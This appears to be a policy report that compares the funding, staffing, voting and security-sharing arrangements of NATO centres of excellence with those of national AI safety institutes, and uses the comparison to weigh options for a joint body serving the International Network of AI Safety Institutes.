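| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up funding, from existing budgets | Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore | S$50 million | Set-up grant, 2022 | Centre for Future Generations |

The Network itself has no common budget. When it first met, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound produced by AI), but this money did not cover the Network's running costs or staff. At about the same time, Adan and colleagues proposed joint funding to pay for a secretariat, keep work going between meetings and help members with few resources take part in working groups.

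A secretariat would be cheap. If the Network matched Helsinki's €5 million budget, with the host paying half and the other nine members splitting the rest equally, each of the nine would owe about €278,000 a year, only a few per cent of the American centre's current budget. Kenya might still need a lower rate. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason the Network has gone without a secretariat for two years.

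### When computing is the main cost

A security centre's main expense is people, but a shared AI laboratory could easily spend more on computing than on salaries. Testers need computing power every time they run a model, and they need a lot of it for tasks that AI agents carry out over many steps. Research that involves training or modifying models needs even more.

The Riga annexes do not make clear who would pay for a large computing cluster. Latvia supplies and maintains the initial computer equipment, and the members share the cost of computer systems for particular projects. The distinction hardly matters for office laptops and a few servers, but for a large cluster it would decide whether the host or the whole membership paid most of the laboratory's budget. The founders of an AI body would therefore have to settle it in the text of their agreement.

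If the members of the invented 40-post centre shared the cost of €20 million a year in computing, on top of its €2 million budget, each post would cost €550,000 instead of €50,000. The state with eight posts would owe €4.4 million, including €1.65 million for the three empty ones. Its finance ministry would soon notice that a single post would bring the same vote and the same test results. Cutting from eight posts to one would save the state about €3.7 million a year in contributions, compared with about €340,000 under the old budget. Riga's formula works because posts are cheap, but with expensive computing it would discourage states from sending the experts the centre needs.

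Under Helsinki's system, the host would instead have to cover half of any increase. If the centre's core budget rose from €5 million to €25 million, Finland would pay €12.5 million and the average fee for the other participants would be about €357,000. If Finland refused to pay more than it does now, the average fee would be about €643,000, nine times the present one, and some of the smaller participants would probably leave.

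A third method is to charge according to the size of each member's economy. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which states built around large shared machines, assigns each member a percentage of the total. For 2026, Germany's share is 20.4%, France's 13.0% and Estonia's 0.17%. At these rates, Germany would pay about €4.1 million of the €20 million for computing, and Estonia about €34,000. Neither country could lower its bill by sending fewer people, and a small state could send several good experts without paying more for the machines.

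The drawback is that the United States, which accounts for nearly half of the Network members' combined economic output, would owe €9 million to €10 million of the €20 million. That is about as much as its own centre receives now, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to it. CERN's scale also rests on a treaty, whereas a state could leave a body like Riga's with twelve months' notice. Losing a member that paid half the computing costs would do far more damage than losing one with a few posts.

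Members could also pay for the tests they order, much as Riga's partners pay for services. But once one government has paid to test a model, the others can learn from the result for free, so each would have a reason to wait for another to order the test.

Finally, companies could provide the computing. The Treasury's October announcement included a new laboratory, separate from the AI Security Institute, that will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. Such credits may do little harm where researchers use the models as tools. A body that judged the models would be in a weaker position, because a developer unhappy with its findings could let the credits run out. Testers often have to run a model on its developer's computers, so an AI body could hardly refuse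 credits altogether. But it could pay for its staff and its own machines with public money, so that its research could continue without the credits.

A mixed formula would probably work best, with office costs shared according to each member's number of posts, computing costs shared according to the size of its economy, and a cap on the largest share. Members could count time on a national supercomputer towards their contributions, which might be easier for some governments than paying cash abroad.

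### Host dominance and free riding

The security centres depend heavily on their hosts, with Latvia covering 65% of its centre's costs and Finland half. A generous host gets a centre started quickly, as Latvia did, and in return gains influence beyond its formal vote. In Riga any sponsor can block a decision, but Latvia also owns the building and appoints the director.

The opposite danger is free riding, where states use a centre's results and leave the cost to others. The centres seem vulnerable to this because much of their work is free to non-members, but Tallinn and Helsinki both have several times as many members as when they were founded. Membership at Riga or Helsinki costs a small part of a defence or foreign ministry's budget and brings training, contacts and a vote. This suggests that an AI secretariat could find enough paying members, but it is little guide to whether a laboratory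 could if it charged each member millions.

Riga's memorandum includes another safeguard, under which a state that joins late may have to pay an initial contribution towards the remaining value of what the others have already bought. This would protect the founders of an AI laboratory much less, because AI chips lose value quickly. A state that waited a few years could join for little, after the founders had paid for the first machines and for learning how to use them. The members could instead base the entry payment on part of what they had spent so far, but a high price would keep out some of the countries they wanted to attract.

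A dominant host is probably less of a problem for a small secretariat than for a laboratory. The host of a secretariat pays more than its share, and the other members get a functioning office. A laboratory's verdicts, however, could affect the sales of particular companies, and if one government paid most of the costs, those verdicts would look like its own. If Britain were that host, an American developer might dismiss an unfavourable result as British industrial policy. Limiting the host's contribution to half would help, but the other members would then have to pay the rest. If they did not, the laboratory would have to be smaller, and Britain might do better to spend the money on its own institute.

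## Finding and keeping staff

NATO's centres of excellence get most of their staff by secondment, in which a government lends an employee, usually for a few years, and keeps paying the salary. AI safety institutes mostly hire their own people, in competition with the companies whose models they test. A joint AI body would probably need seconded staff for some posts and direct hires for others.

### Secondment under the Riga memorandum

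Every member of the Riga centre holds at least one post, so a state cannot get a vote without committing to send somebody. If it sends only one person, the memorandum on Likumi.lv requires that person to live in Riga. Without this rule, a government could meet its obligation by adding the centre's work to the duties of an officer at home.

The members promise "suitable and qualified personnel" who fit job descriptions approved by the steering committee. This is meant to stop governments from sending people they have no other place for, but the director has no right to refuse a nominee. The director can move someone who is in the wrong job to another one for up to 180 days, if the steering committee is informed and the person's own government does not object.

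The director gives everyone their daily instructions, while each government keeps full command of its own people and the power to discipline them. Few defence ministries would lend an officer on other terms. A home ministry could still load its officer in Riga with national work, so the members also agreed to keep national duties to a minimum. The director reports on a person's performance only if the home government asks.

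When a state cannot fill a post for more than 120 days, it must tell the director in writing. The director may then coordinate with that state to ask the other members to fill the post for an agreed period. This keeps the work going without taking the post away from the state. The state loses its voting rights only after a year. Not all the founders started on time. Germany signed in July 2014 on the understanding that it would probably send nobody before January 2015, which left two of the 20 posts without a German for the first six months.

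Latvia appoints the director for four years, but the first director was to serve eight to give the new centre some continuity. Letting Latvia choose spares the members a regular contest over whose candidate gets the job. It gives them little protection from a poor choice, although the director answers to the steering committee.

Latvia also agreed to pay its own staff at the centre on NATO's international civilian pay scale, to "ensure and sustain the required levels of expertise". The other members made no such promise. Latvia originally held most of the posts, so its promise may matter more to the quality of the centre's work than any of the rules on nominees. The centre's founders evidently doubted that ordinary national salaries would attract and keep the right people, even in a field with far less commercial demand than AI.

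### Vacancies, rotation and part-time directors

The centres publish little about how well secondment works. One of the few public vacancy figures is for the centre for operations in confined and shallow waters in Kiel. *About the NATO Centres of Excellence located in Germany* (2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service, reports that only 28 of the centre's 39 posts were filled in February 2025. NATO had accredited the centre 16 years earlier.

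Germany supplied 19 of the 28 people, 13 of them military and six civilian. The other nine sponsors, which included the United States, Italy and Poland, supplied nine. German rules limit German staff to 45% at any centre Germany hosts, but Germans made up 68% of the people in Kiel and would have made up 49% even with every post filled. The research service does not explain how officials calculate the limit, and they may exclude some kinds of post. Still, the figures suggest that a centre can become less multinational than its founders intended without anyone choosing this.

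Kiel's figures don't show how many posts are empty at other centres, but every government saves a salary when it leaves a post empty. A government can also withdraw gradually by not replacing officers when their postings end, as the United States has begun to do.

It would be just as useful to know whether governments send their best people or whoever is free. They have some reason to send whoever is free, because they lose a good specialist for years and get the same products whomever they send. But the centres do not normally publish their staff's qualifications or length of service, so outsiders can only suspect that this happens. Academics seem to come in mainly for particular projects, like the lawyers who wrote the Tallinn Manual. Hiring temporary consultants is one way to bring in people from outside defence ministries.

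Rotation also causes a loss of knowledge, though the best evidence comes from military missions rather than the centres themselves. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that Italy's centre for security force assistance (the training of other countries' forces) regards staff rotation and missing historical knowledge as a main challenge for missions. The centre proposes a pool of specialists who would follow each mission remotely, help with handovers and preserve institutional memory.

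The centres may need something similar for themselves, because an officer who leaves one may have no obvious replacement elsewhere in the alliance. *NATO Centres of Excellence* (Corbe, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, claims that the centres collectively hold more expertise in niche professions than the rest of NATO still does.

Some directors have another, much larger job. In early 2025 the head of the Kiel centre was a German rear admiral who also commanded a flotilla, and a naval captain ran the centre day to day. The director of the air power centre in Kalkar was an American four-star general with three other commands, including NATO's Allied Air Command. Such a director gives a centre direct access to the people who might use its advice, but cannot have much time to run the centre.

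### How AI safety institutes hire

Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI. The American one had around a dozen employees in October 2024, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The American institute has since advertised for more.

The British institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". The table combines the pay bands from two of its job adverts, *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* (AI Security Institute) and *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* (IT Jobs Watch).

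| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up about half of the total, and presumably lets the government pay specialists more without raising salaries across the civil service. Staff in non-technical roles earn much less. The AI Security Institute advertised its *Head of Business Operations* role at £67,250 to £79,440.

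In December 2025 NIST advertised technical posts at the American centre, in Washington or San Francisco, paying between $120,579 and $195,200. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which argues for more federal capacity in AI, says federal pay scales reach a maximum of around $250,000, which it describes as a fraction of what companies pay even a median AI specialist.

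*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the pay gap. The institute's *Careers* page gives some idea of what it offers instead of money: early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish and to do research without pressure to make a product. A joint body would have to offer much the same. If companies gave it less access to their models than they give the national institutes, it would struggle both to recruit staff and to test the models.

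Pay is only part of the difficulty. British law normally requires the civil service to appoint on merit after fair and open competition, but the people the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, called "Class Approvals". The institute could make a small number of appointments without open competition, provided the roles were of agreed types and candidates had technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the number of exceptions allowed and later offered the scheme to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it approves at senior grades.

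Such exceptions are temporary. Stuart (2024), the head of the Commission, wrote to government departments that the initial approval is for periods of up to two years. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a comparable shortcut. In one vacancy notice, it uses a "direct-hire authority" for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, which lets officials skip rating and ranking the applicants. The centre can extend such an appointment to four years without another competition. Directly hired testers may therefore leave as quickly as seconded officers, so an AI institute needs good handovers as much as a NATO centre does.

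Some obstacles come after hiring. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the British institute who now works for an American non-profit, says that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. He also thinks that well-meant practices such as name-blind applications and standard interview panels can make it harder to recognise rare technical talent.

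Several of the British institute's leaders have also left their posts. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung, who was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up those full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These departures alone don't show how well the institute keeps its staff. It would have to publish its turnover rate for anyone to judge that.

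### Staff who come from AI companies

Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI, and Irving worked at AI companies before joining the institute. An institute that wants people who have built advanced models can recruit them from few places besides such companies. But its staff may then have to evaluate a former employer or a company they hope to join, and some may still own shares in one. Araujo and colleagues note that some analysts see close relations with industry as productive but worry about the institutes' impartiality.

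In the spring of 2026 the American centre lost a director because of this concern, or something close to it. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Collin Burns had to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

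Fall came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and so had no such tie, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. The director of NIST became acting head of the centre while keeping an existing job.

Britain had a related case in September, when Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, over a role at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes the chair of a parliamentary committee as saying questions remained about conflicts of interest.

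The NATO centres offer little guidance on staff ties to suppliers. The conflict-of-interest rule in the Riga centre's memorandum bars staff from representing their own state on the steering committee, which protects the members from one another but does not cover suppliers. The American centre requires technical staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. This should reveal shares in an AI company, but not whether someone hopes to work there.

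A joint body could go further and bar new staff from testing a former employer's models for, say, two years. An institute with 100 technical staff could probably manage this, but one with a dozen might have nobody qualified left to test a particular company's model. The founders should also decide who can veto an appointment. If a steering committee had to approve each tester by consensus, any government in a dispute with a company could block everyone who had worked there. It would be safer for the committee to agree the conflict-of-interest rules in advance and leave individual appointments to the director.

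### Which posts to fill by secondment

No member of the Network appears to run a public scheme for lending staff to another member's institute, but some already have ways to bring in people from outside. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements, and the British institute takes civil servants on loan and accepts secondments from certain other UK public bodies. Governments could open similar routes to one another's staff without founding a new organisation.

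Secondment works best for liaison and policy posts. A Japanese official in a joint secretariat is useful because they know whom to call in Tokyo, and they become less useful after ten years away. Even within Britain, the AI Security Institute advertised for a "seasoned Whitehall operator" as its *Strategy Lead*, meaning someone who already knew how the government worked. Secondment could also get round nationality rules. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but other staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. An American or Japanese citizen without settled status in Britain would normally not qualify for a policy job there, but could perhaps do similar work on loan.

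Posts for drafting standards could also go to seconded staff, since a draft is more likely to be adopted if the people writing it know what their own institutes will accept. The Network finished its first formal guidance 20 months after its launch, so someone on a one-year secondment could have left well before the end. A minimum of two years, with a few weeks' overlap between one person and the next, seems sensible.

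A joint body should directly hire the people who test models and build the testing software, at close to market pay. A national institute with a dozen people would lose about 8% of its staff by lending one, and would be most reluctant to lend its best engineer. Vacancies would also do more harm than at the Kiel centre, where a study of shallow-water operations can wait for the next officer. A company that has offered a model for testing before release is unlikely to wait 120 days for a member state to report that it has nobody to send. Companies will also want to know who is responsible for a leak, and a director who cannot discipline or dismiss the testers would struggle to reassure them.

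Short visits by testers would still be worthwhile. Two institutes that disagree about a result could learn a lot if an engineer from each spent a month running the other's tests. However, British vetting rules usually require two years' residence, so many visitors could not do classified work.

If members insisted on secondment for testers too, they could use the British method of paying them, in which each government would pay its usual salary and a common fund would add an allowance. At the highest British rate, allowances for 20 testers would cost about £1.5 million a year, which is small compared with the likely cost of computing. This would help with pay but would not solve the problems of vacancies and discipline.

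The Network cannot employ staff in its present form. The host's national institute could employ the testers, or the members could give a new centre the legal capacity to do so. Either way, the host's citizens would probably fill most of the posts unless the centre recruited abroad. A limit on host staff, like Germany's 45%, would not help if the other members sent no one, because it would only stop the host from filling the vacant posts. Opening technical posts to applicants of any nationality and sponsoring their visas, as the British institute does for some of its posts, would do more to keep the staff international.

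## Deciding what the centre works on

Each year a centre's steering committee approves a programme of work, which lists the studies, courses and events for the next calendar year. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the Riga centre's plans for 2026 include research on the misuse of generative AI, a multinational communications exercise, an academic journal and a large conference. NATO bodies, member states and partners can all request items, and any member state can veto the programme.

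### How a request gets into the programme

Suppose a NATO headquarters wants the Riga centre to study faked videos of its commanders. It enters a request in an online tool that Allied Command Transformation runs, naming itself and the centre, briefly describing the work and giving a timetable. The command recommends that the headquarters talk to the centre before submitting the request, to work out how many people the job needs. Requests should normally be in before June for work in the following year.

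The centre checks whether it has the expertise and staff, and answers through the tool. If there are more requests than the centres can handle, the command ranks the requests. The command also assigns each centre a contact at command headquarters, usually an officer at about the rank of major or lieutenant colonel, who helps develop the programme and follows its progress.

The director then drafts the programme for the new year. Under the Riga memorandum, published on Likumi.lv, the draft has to take account of NATO's requests, the members' own requests, partners' suggestions and cost. The committee must receive its papers at least 45 days before it meets, so for a meeting on 15 November they would have to go out by 1 October. If the members accept, the study of faked videos becomes part of the programme. When the centre has finished the study, the headquarters tells the command, which updates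 the entry.

Some requests are for teaching. SHAPE, NATO's operational headquarters, asked the stability policing centre in Vicenza for a course on collecting evidence from battlefields, and the centre taught it to Ukrainian forces.

A headquarters that misses the June deadline may have to wait for the programme after next. A request made in July 2026 would be too late for the 2027 programme, and the next regular one starts 18 months later, in January 2028. For urgent jobs, the Riga director can take a request to the committee outside the yearly cycle, and the members can decide without meeting in person. The chair may also consider such requests if they fit within the approved budget. Even then, a centre with 20 posts and a full programme may have nobody free to do the work.

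### Why NATO can ask but cannot order

At the Riga centre, NATO's requests have first priority, but the centre can act on them only if its steering committee approves the work and provides the resources. NATO C2COE, the command and control centre in Utrecht, explains in its FAQ that this is because the sponsoring nations own the centres, which are outside NATO's command structure.

NATO does have some indirect influence, because a centre that kept refusing its requests would presumably have to explain why at its next reassessment. In a July 2026 article, Allied Command Transformation claims only that NATO's requests help to shape each programme, alongside the priorities of the sponsors and others. This is probably closer to what happens than strict priority for NATO's requests, because the sponsors fund the centres.

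The Network has no customer with this kind of priority. If governments set up a joint AI centre, they would have to decide whether a summit or the G20 could put its requests ahead of the members' own. If neither could, the centre would probably spend most of its time on whatever its largest contributors wanted.

### Who can approve and who can block

Each sponsor of the Riga centre has one vote, however many posts it fills, so Latvia, with 13 of the original 20 posts, has no more power to approve or block a decision than Estonia has with one. A decision passes if at least one member votes yes and none votes no. Any one of the seven founding members could therefore pass a decision if the other six abstained, or block one that the other six supported.

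A government can abstain on a project it dislikes without stopping the others from going ahead. Abstaining saves it no money, because the cost formula depends only on posts, so a state that abstained on every project would still pay its full share of all of them.

Hybrid CoE in Helsinki has almost the same rule, but under its memorandum only members "present and voting" count, so a state cannot block a decision by staying away. The memorandum also allows the Steering Board's rules of procedure to provide for other ways of voting, so the Board could relax the rule for some decisions without asking every government to amend the memorandum.

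| | Riga | Helsinki | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | At least one yes and no votes against | The same, unless the rules provide otherwise | No voting rule in the mission statement |
| Chair | A Latvian official, without a vote | Chosen by the Board for three years | United States from 2024; Britain coordinates since December 2025 |
| Director | Appointed by Latvia, without a vote | Appointed by the Board | None |
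| Others who attend | Allied Command Transformation, without a vote | EU and NATO staff, without a vote | Outside experts and companies at some meetings |
| New members | Every existing sponsor must sign | Simple majority of the Board | No rule in the mission statement |
| Changes to the founding text | Unanimous written consent | Unanimous written consent | No rule in the mission statement |

In Helsinki, inviting a new state takes a simple majority, or 18 votes if all 35 participants vote. The new participant then has the same right as the others to block the work programme, even if 17 states voted against admitting it.

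Consensus also becomes harder to reach as a body grows. If each member independently had a 5% chance of objecting to any proposal, a proposal would pass about 70% of the time with seven members, 60% with ten and 17% with 35. The Helsinki centre has kept working with more than 30 participants, so objections there must be much rarer than that, or the members settle them before the vote. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much work the consensus rule prevents, because a director who expects one government to object can leave the item out of the draft.

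The Riga memorandum has no fallback for a year in which the members cannot agree on a programme or a budget. An AI centre that tests models would need one, because it would have to pay for staff and computers every month whether or not the members agreed. The simplest fallback would be to continue the previous year's budget and any unfinished projects until the members reached agreement.

### Strengths and faults of the model

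Allied Command Transformation considers the centres' independence one of their greatest strengths. One reason is that all 32 allies must agree on a NATO position, while a centre needs only the consent of its sponsors, some of whom can abstain. For example, the Riga centre's survey of online manipulation counted coordinated pro-Western posts as well as pro-Kremlin ones. A NATO press office would probably have found the pro-Western figures awkward to publish. An AI body might similarly need to report that a model from a member's leading company had failed a test.

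But independence from NATO does not make a centre independent of its host. Every Riga sponsor can reject the draft programme, but the director, whom Latvia appoints, writes it. The other sponsors see a finished list and are more likely to ask for small changes than to write a new one. Latvia also supplies the chair, who runs the meetings and oversees the committee's decisions between meetings. Neither the director nor the chair has a vote, but influence over the draft may matter more. In Helsinki the Board chooses both, which gives the other members a safeguard against the country that pays half the budget. The founders of an AI centre should let its board do the same, especially if the host is also home to the companies whose models the centre tests.

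Consensus gives every state a veto, including one that contributes very little. A member of the Riga centre can lose its vote by not contributing, but a state that fills one post and pays on time can block the programme indefinitely. In AI, a government might want to veto a test to protect a national company.

Duplication is harder for a steering committee to prevent, because each committee approves only its own centre's programme and none has the job of comparing all 30. The Vicenza centre studies how policing can help against hybrid warfare and how hostile states use migration as a weapon, both close to the Helsinki centre's main subject. It is also planning work on unmanned systems, which the Norwegian cold weather centre already tests in the Arctic. Each centre can reasonably claim its own angle on these subjects.

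Allied Command Transformation has tried to make this comparison itself. In 2025 it held coordination meetings for the six clusters of centres and gave the centres more centralised guidance on NATO's priorities. The command reports that this has made the centres more responsive and given them a clearer sense of direction, though it offers no figures. The changes may well reduce overlap and help requests reach the right centre, but they cannot remove a member's veto, reduce a host's influence or replace the yearly cycle. They could also weaken the centres' independence if the command's guidance became so detailed that the steering committees did little more than approve it.

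### How the Network sets its agenda

In its fact sheet on the Network's launch, NIST named the American institute as the first chair and left the members to discuss the Network's governance, structure and meeting frequency in San Francisco. The members started with three topics: the risks of synthetic content, testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment for advanced systems.

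Britain took over as Network Coordinator in December 2025. UK AISI describes this as its role "in 2026", which sounds like a one-year term, but neither UK AISI nor the government's announcement explains how the members will choose the next coordinator. The Network has no steering committee that could vote on the choice.

Members that volunteer do most of the work. According to the Australian Department of Industry (2025), Australia and Canada led the drafting of a research agenda on AI-generated content, while Singapore and Britain each led one strand of a joint test of AI agents. The directors discussed the results in Vancouver in July 2025, and all ten members except Kenya took part.

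Members also seem free to choose which of the Network's plans they support. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* names the members that back it and will refer to it when planning their own work, but it does not commit anyone to a particular project. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by a Washington think tank that Microsoft supported, described the arrangement as "consensus or opt-in only" by default, because the founding statement from Seoul set no rule.

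UK AISI's summary of the San Diego meeting lists five questions that the members left open:

- whether evaluators should build their tests around a theory of how a model could cause harm
- what evaluators should do first when time and money are short
- what information they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model

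UK AISI reports that by July 2026 three institutes had each taken one question and published an answer under their own name: France on priorities, Canada on sharing information and Singapore on testing whole systems. They didn't have to wait for ten governments to approve the text, and the other members could disagree without blocking it. But relying on volunteers may leave some questions unanswered, and none of the new papers listed covers theories of harm or report templates.

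The Network's calendar depends largely on events that others organise. Its directors met beside a machine learning conference in Vancouver, and later meetings in San Diego and Seoul were also held beside such conferences. In between, the members planned to agree their next priorities at the AI summit in India. This gives them regular contact at little cost, but it also ties them to a summit series that, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), still has informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host sets.

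### Proposals to reform the Network

Most of the detailed proposals date from the weeks before the San Francisco meeting. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes and full access to shared resources. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, which could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. The tiers would also allow some contact with China, which could join as an associate or have individual research institutions take part as observers.

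Adan and colleagues suggested limiting companies' observer status. Developers would be invited to groups that needed their technical knowledge, such as one on standard test methods, but kept out of any group that set the Network's priorities. This seems a sensible rule for any AI body, because a developer can explain how its model works without helping to decide what the testers look for.

They also proposed a small secretariat. The institutes with the most developed programmes, at the time the British and American ones, would hold permanent seats, and one to three more seats would rotate among the other core members. The American seat would look less secure now, because Congress decides the American centre's funding each year.

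*Safer together* (2024), which draws on a report by the non-profit The Future Society, compares three ways to run a secretariat. The secretariat could rotate among members, as the G7's does, which shares influence but loses knowledge at each handover and lets every new host change the priorities. A permanent office in one country would be steadier, but other members might see it as biased towards its host. An international organisation such as the OECD could offer established funding rules and legal protections, but its procedures might be slow and companies might find it harder to give it access to their models.

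In practice the Network is closest to the rotating model, since it moved from an American chair to a British coordinator in a little over a year. It has no permanent staff to carry knowledge from one leader to the next. A small permanent office, with a coordinator who changes every two or three years, would keep most of the benefits of rotation and lose less knowledge at each handover.

CSIS proposed that members' influence should grow with their contributions of money, time and expertise, and expected this to favour Britain and the United States. This would reward the members that do the work, but it would also give the most influence to governments with the largest AI industries or the closest ties to them, and smaller members might see little reason to stay. The Riga centre shows that a host can pay for most of a centre without getting extra votes.

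CSIS advised the Network to begin with a few projects that it could finish soon, and warned that it could lose time and focus if every member led a different project. Adan and colleagues preferred working groups, some permanent and some for a single project, so that the members would not all be limited to what the least interested of them would accept. They would have left out the question of how much risk from AI is acceptable. The answer depends more on values than on measurement, and governments are unlikely to want technical staff to decide it for them.

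### What should need everyone's agreement

The Network's work on agents suggests that decisions about testing should be separate from decisions about common guidance. Singapore and Britain led the joint test of agents in 2025, and a year later common guidance was still a planned next step. If the members had needed to agree on guidance before anyone could test, they would have had no results to base it on. Agents would also have kept changing in the meantime, since companies now release new models every few months.

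Two or three institutes should therefore be free to start a test, build a tool or draft a method without the others' approval. They should tell all the members their plans and give them a short time, perhaps two weeks, to join. The results should carry only the names of the institutes that did the work. Another member should be able to stop a project only on narrow grounds, for example if it would reveal something that member had supplied in confidence.

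The Network should require full agreement for anything it publishes in the name of all its members, for the use of common money and for changes to its founding text. A document issued by ten members is more useful to a company or a standards body if all ten can defend it. Members could admit newcomers by majority, as Helsinki does, with less worry than in a body where every newcomer can block the whole programme.

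The rule for sharing costs should match the way projects are chosen. At the Riga centre, a member that abstains still pays, which is tolerable when the money goes on conferences and travel. If a test needs millions of pounds' worth of computing, the institutes that want it should pay for it. Some others will then use the results for free, but that is probably better than giving them a reason to vote against the test.

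A serious drawback of opt-in work is that the best-funded institutes will usually move first. By the time the others see a method, the choices in it may be hard to undo, and a country like Kenya could end up approving or rejecting tests it had no part in designing. Even a modest joint fund, of the kind Adan and colleagues suggested, could pay for a researcher from such a country to join a project from the start.

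Specialisation can leave institutes relying on one another for critical safety work, and *Safer together* warns that they could suffer if a political dispute ended their cooperation. This is another reason for at least two institutes to be able to run any important test.

A joint centre with its own staff could still use a yearly programme for courses, guidance and long-term research. But it should leave part of its capacity, perhaps a third of its testers' time, for the director to assign during the year, reporting to the committee afterwards. Otherwise a request to test a new model would have to wait for a committee meeting or for someone to finish another job, and the model might be on sale before testing began.

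## Sharing classified and sensitive findings

Members of a shared centre can approve a study without being able to show one another all the evidence behind it. Each government's secrecy laws limit what it may pass on, and under the Riga memorandum those laws take precedence wherever they conflict with it. An AI body would face the same limits, and would also be restricted in what it could share because much of what it learned would belong to companies.

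### What states need before they share a secret

Governments that share classified information want assurance that the recipient will protect it. States normally give this assurance in a security agreement, and NATO's members have had a common one since 1997. Each ally agrees to protect information that the others mark as classified, keep it at the same classification level, use it only for the alliance's purposes, and get consent from the originator (the state or body that produced it) before passing it outside NATO.

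NATO has four levels of classification, from restricted to top secret. Anyone who reads material at the upper three needs a work-related reason and a security clearance, which their own government grants after a background check. Secondment makes this fairly simple, because a government can vet its officers before lending them. An AI centre that hired engineers directly from any country would have to ask each engineer's home government for a clearance, and some of those governments would have no security agreement with the host.

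The centre also needs controlled-entry rooms and computers that a security authority has approved. Latvia provides the authority that accredits the Riga centre's rooms and computers to NATO standards, at no cost to the other members.

AI testing is hard to do in such rooms. Testers often reach a model over the internet, on its developer's servers, so every question goes to the company. An institute could not send test questions drawn from secret weapons research this way. It would need either a copy of the model inside an approved room, which few developers would want to provide, or cleared staff and approved computers at the company.

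Each classified document carries a marking that states its level and who may read it. If a paper at the Tallinn centre were marked for release only to NATO members and Japan, a Japanese officer there could read it but a South Korean colleague could not.

A recipient may not lower a document's classification or pass it on without the originator's consent, and this also applies to material the recipient uses in its own reports. If one page of a centre's 40-page study draws on a secret German assessment, the whole study is secret until the centre removes that page or Germany agrees to release it. If the study draws on secrets from three states, any one of them can block its release.

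### The security clauses in three memorandums

Section 13 of the Riga memorandum, published on Likumi.lv, covers security in seven short paragraphs. Latvia guards the outside of the building. Inside, the director is in charge of visits, clearances and information security, under Latvian and NATO rules. Each member is responsible for its own staff's conduct and for how it handles anything the centre sends it. Contractors and consultants sign non-disclosure agreements. For everything else, the section refers to two NATO policies from 2002, one on classified information and one on unclassified information that still needs managing.

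The memorandum can be this short because NATO had already written the detailed rules. The founders of an AI body would have no common policy of this kind to cite, so they would have to write or borrow one.

The Riga texts distinguish between information that members bring to the centre ("background") and information that the centre's work produces ("foreground"). If NATO asked Riga for a study of a disinformation campaign and Poland contributed a police file, the file would be background and the study foreground. NATO would get the right to use and distribute the study and whatever parts of the file it needed to understand the study. Both rights are subject to any restrictions the information's owner applies, so Poland could still stop the file from being shared further. The centre normally owns the intellectual property in what it produces.

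The centre and its sponsors must also coordinate with Allied Command Transformation before they comment publicly on work they have done for NATO, unless the law requires them to speak. It is unclear from the text whether "coordination" means asking permission or only giving notice.

The NATO centre for explosive ordnance disposal, in Trenčín, Slovakia, has almost the same rules as the Riga centre. Section 14 of the Trenčín memorandum cites the same two NATO policies and gives the host and the director the same jobs, but it lacks Riga's clauses on contractors and on the conduct of members' staff.

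The Trenčín centre's subject is probably more dangerous than Riga's. Its tasks include keeping a technical library of munitions and the procedures for making them safe, which could help bomb-makers as well as bomb disposal officers. States remain responsible for their own specific procedures and can share and compare them through the centre, so a state can keep its most revealing methods to itself. AI institutes have a similar problem with their tests, since a method that brings out a model's dangerous ability so that it can be measured can also help someone use that ability.

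Some participants in the Helsinki centre belong to the EU but not to NATO, so its founders could not simply cite NATO's policy. Under Section 8 of the Helsinki memorandum, classified information is subject to the arrangements that already apply to it. The Steering Board approves internal security rules that set a common minimum, and any stricter information agreement between participants prevails over them.

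All three memorandums keep their secrecy provisions in force after a member leaves or the centre closes. This matters most at the Helsinki centre, where a departing state need only try to give three months' notice. Its memorandum is not binding, so a former participant's promise to protect secrets is only political, and legal protection has to come from the underlying security agreements. The memorandum's security section also has no rule on returning documents.

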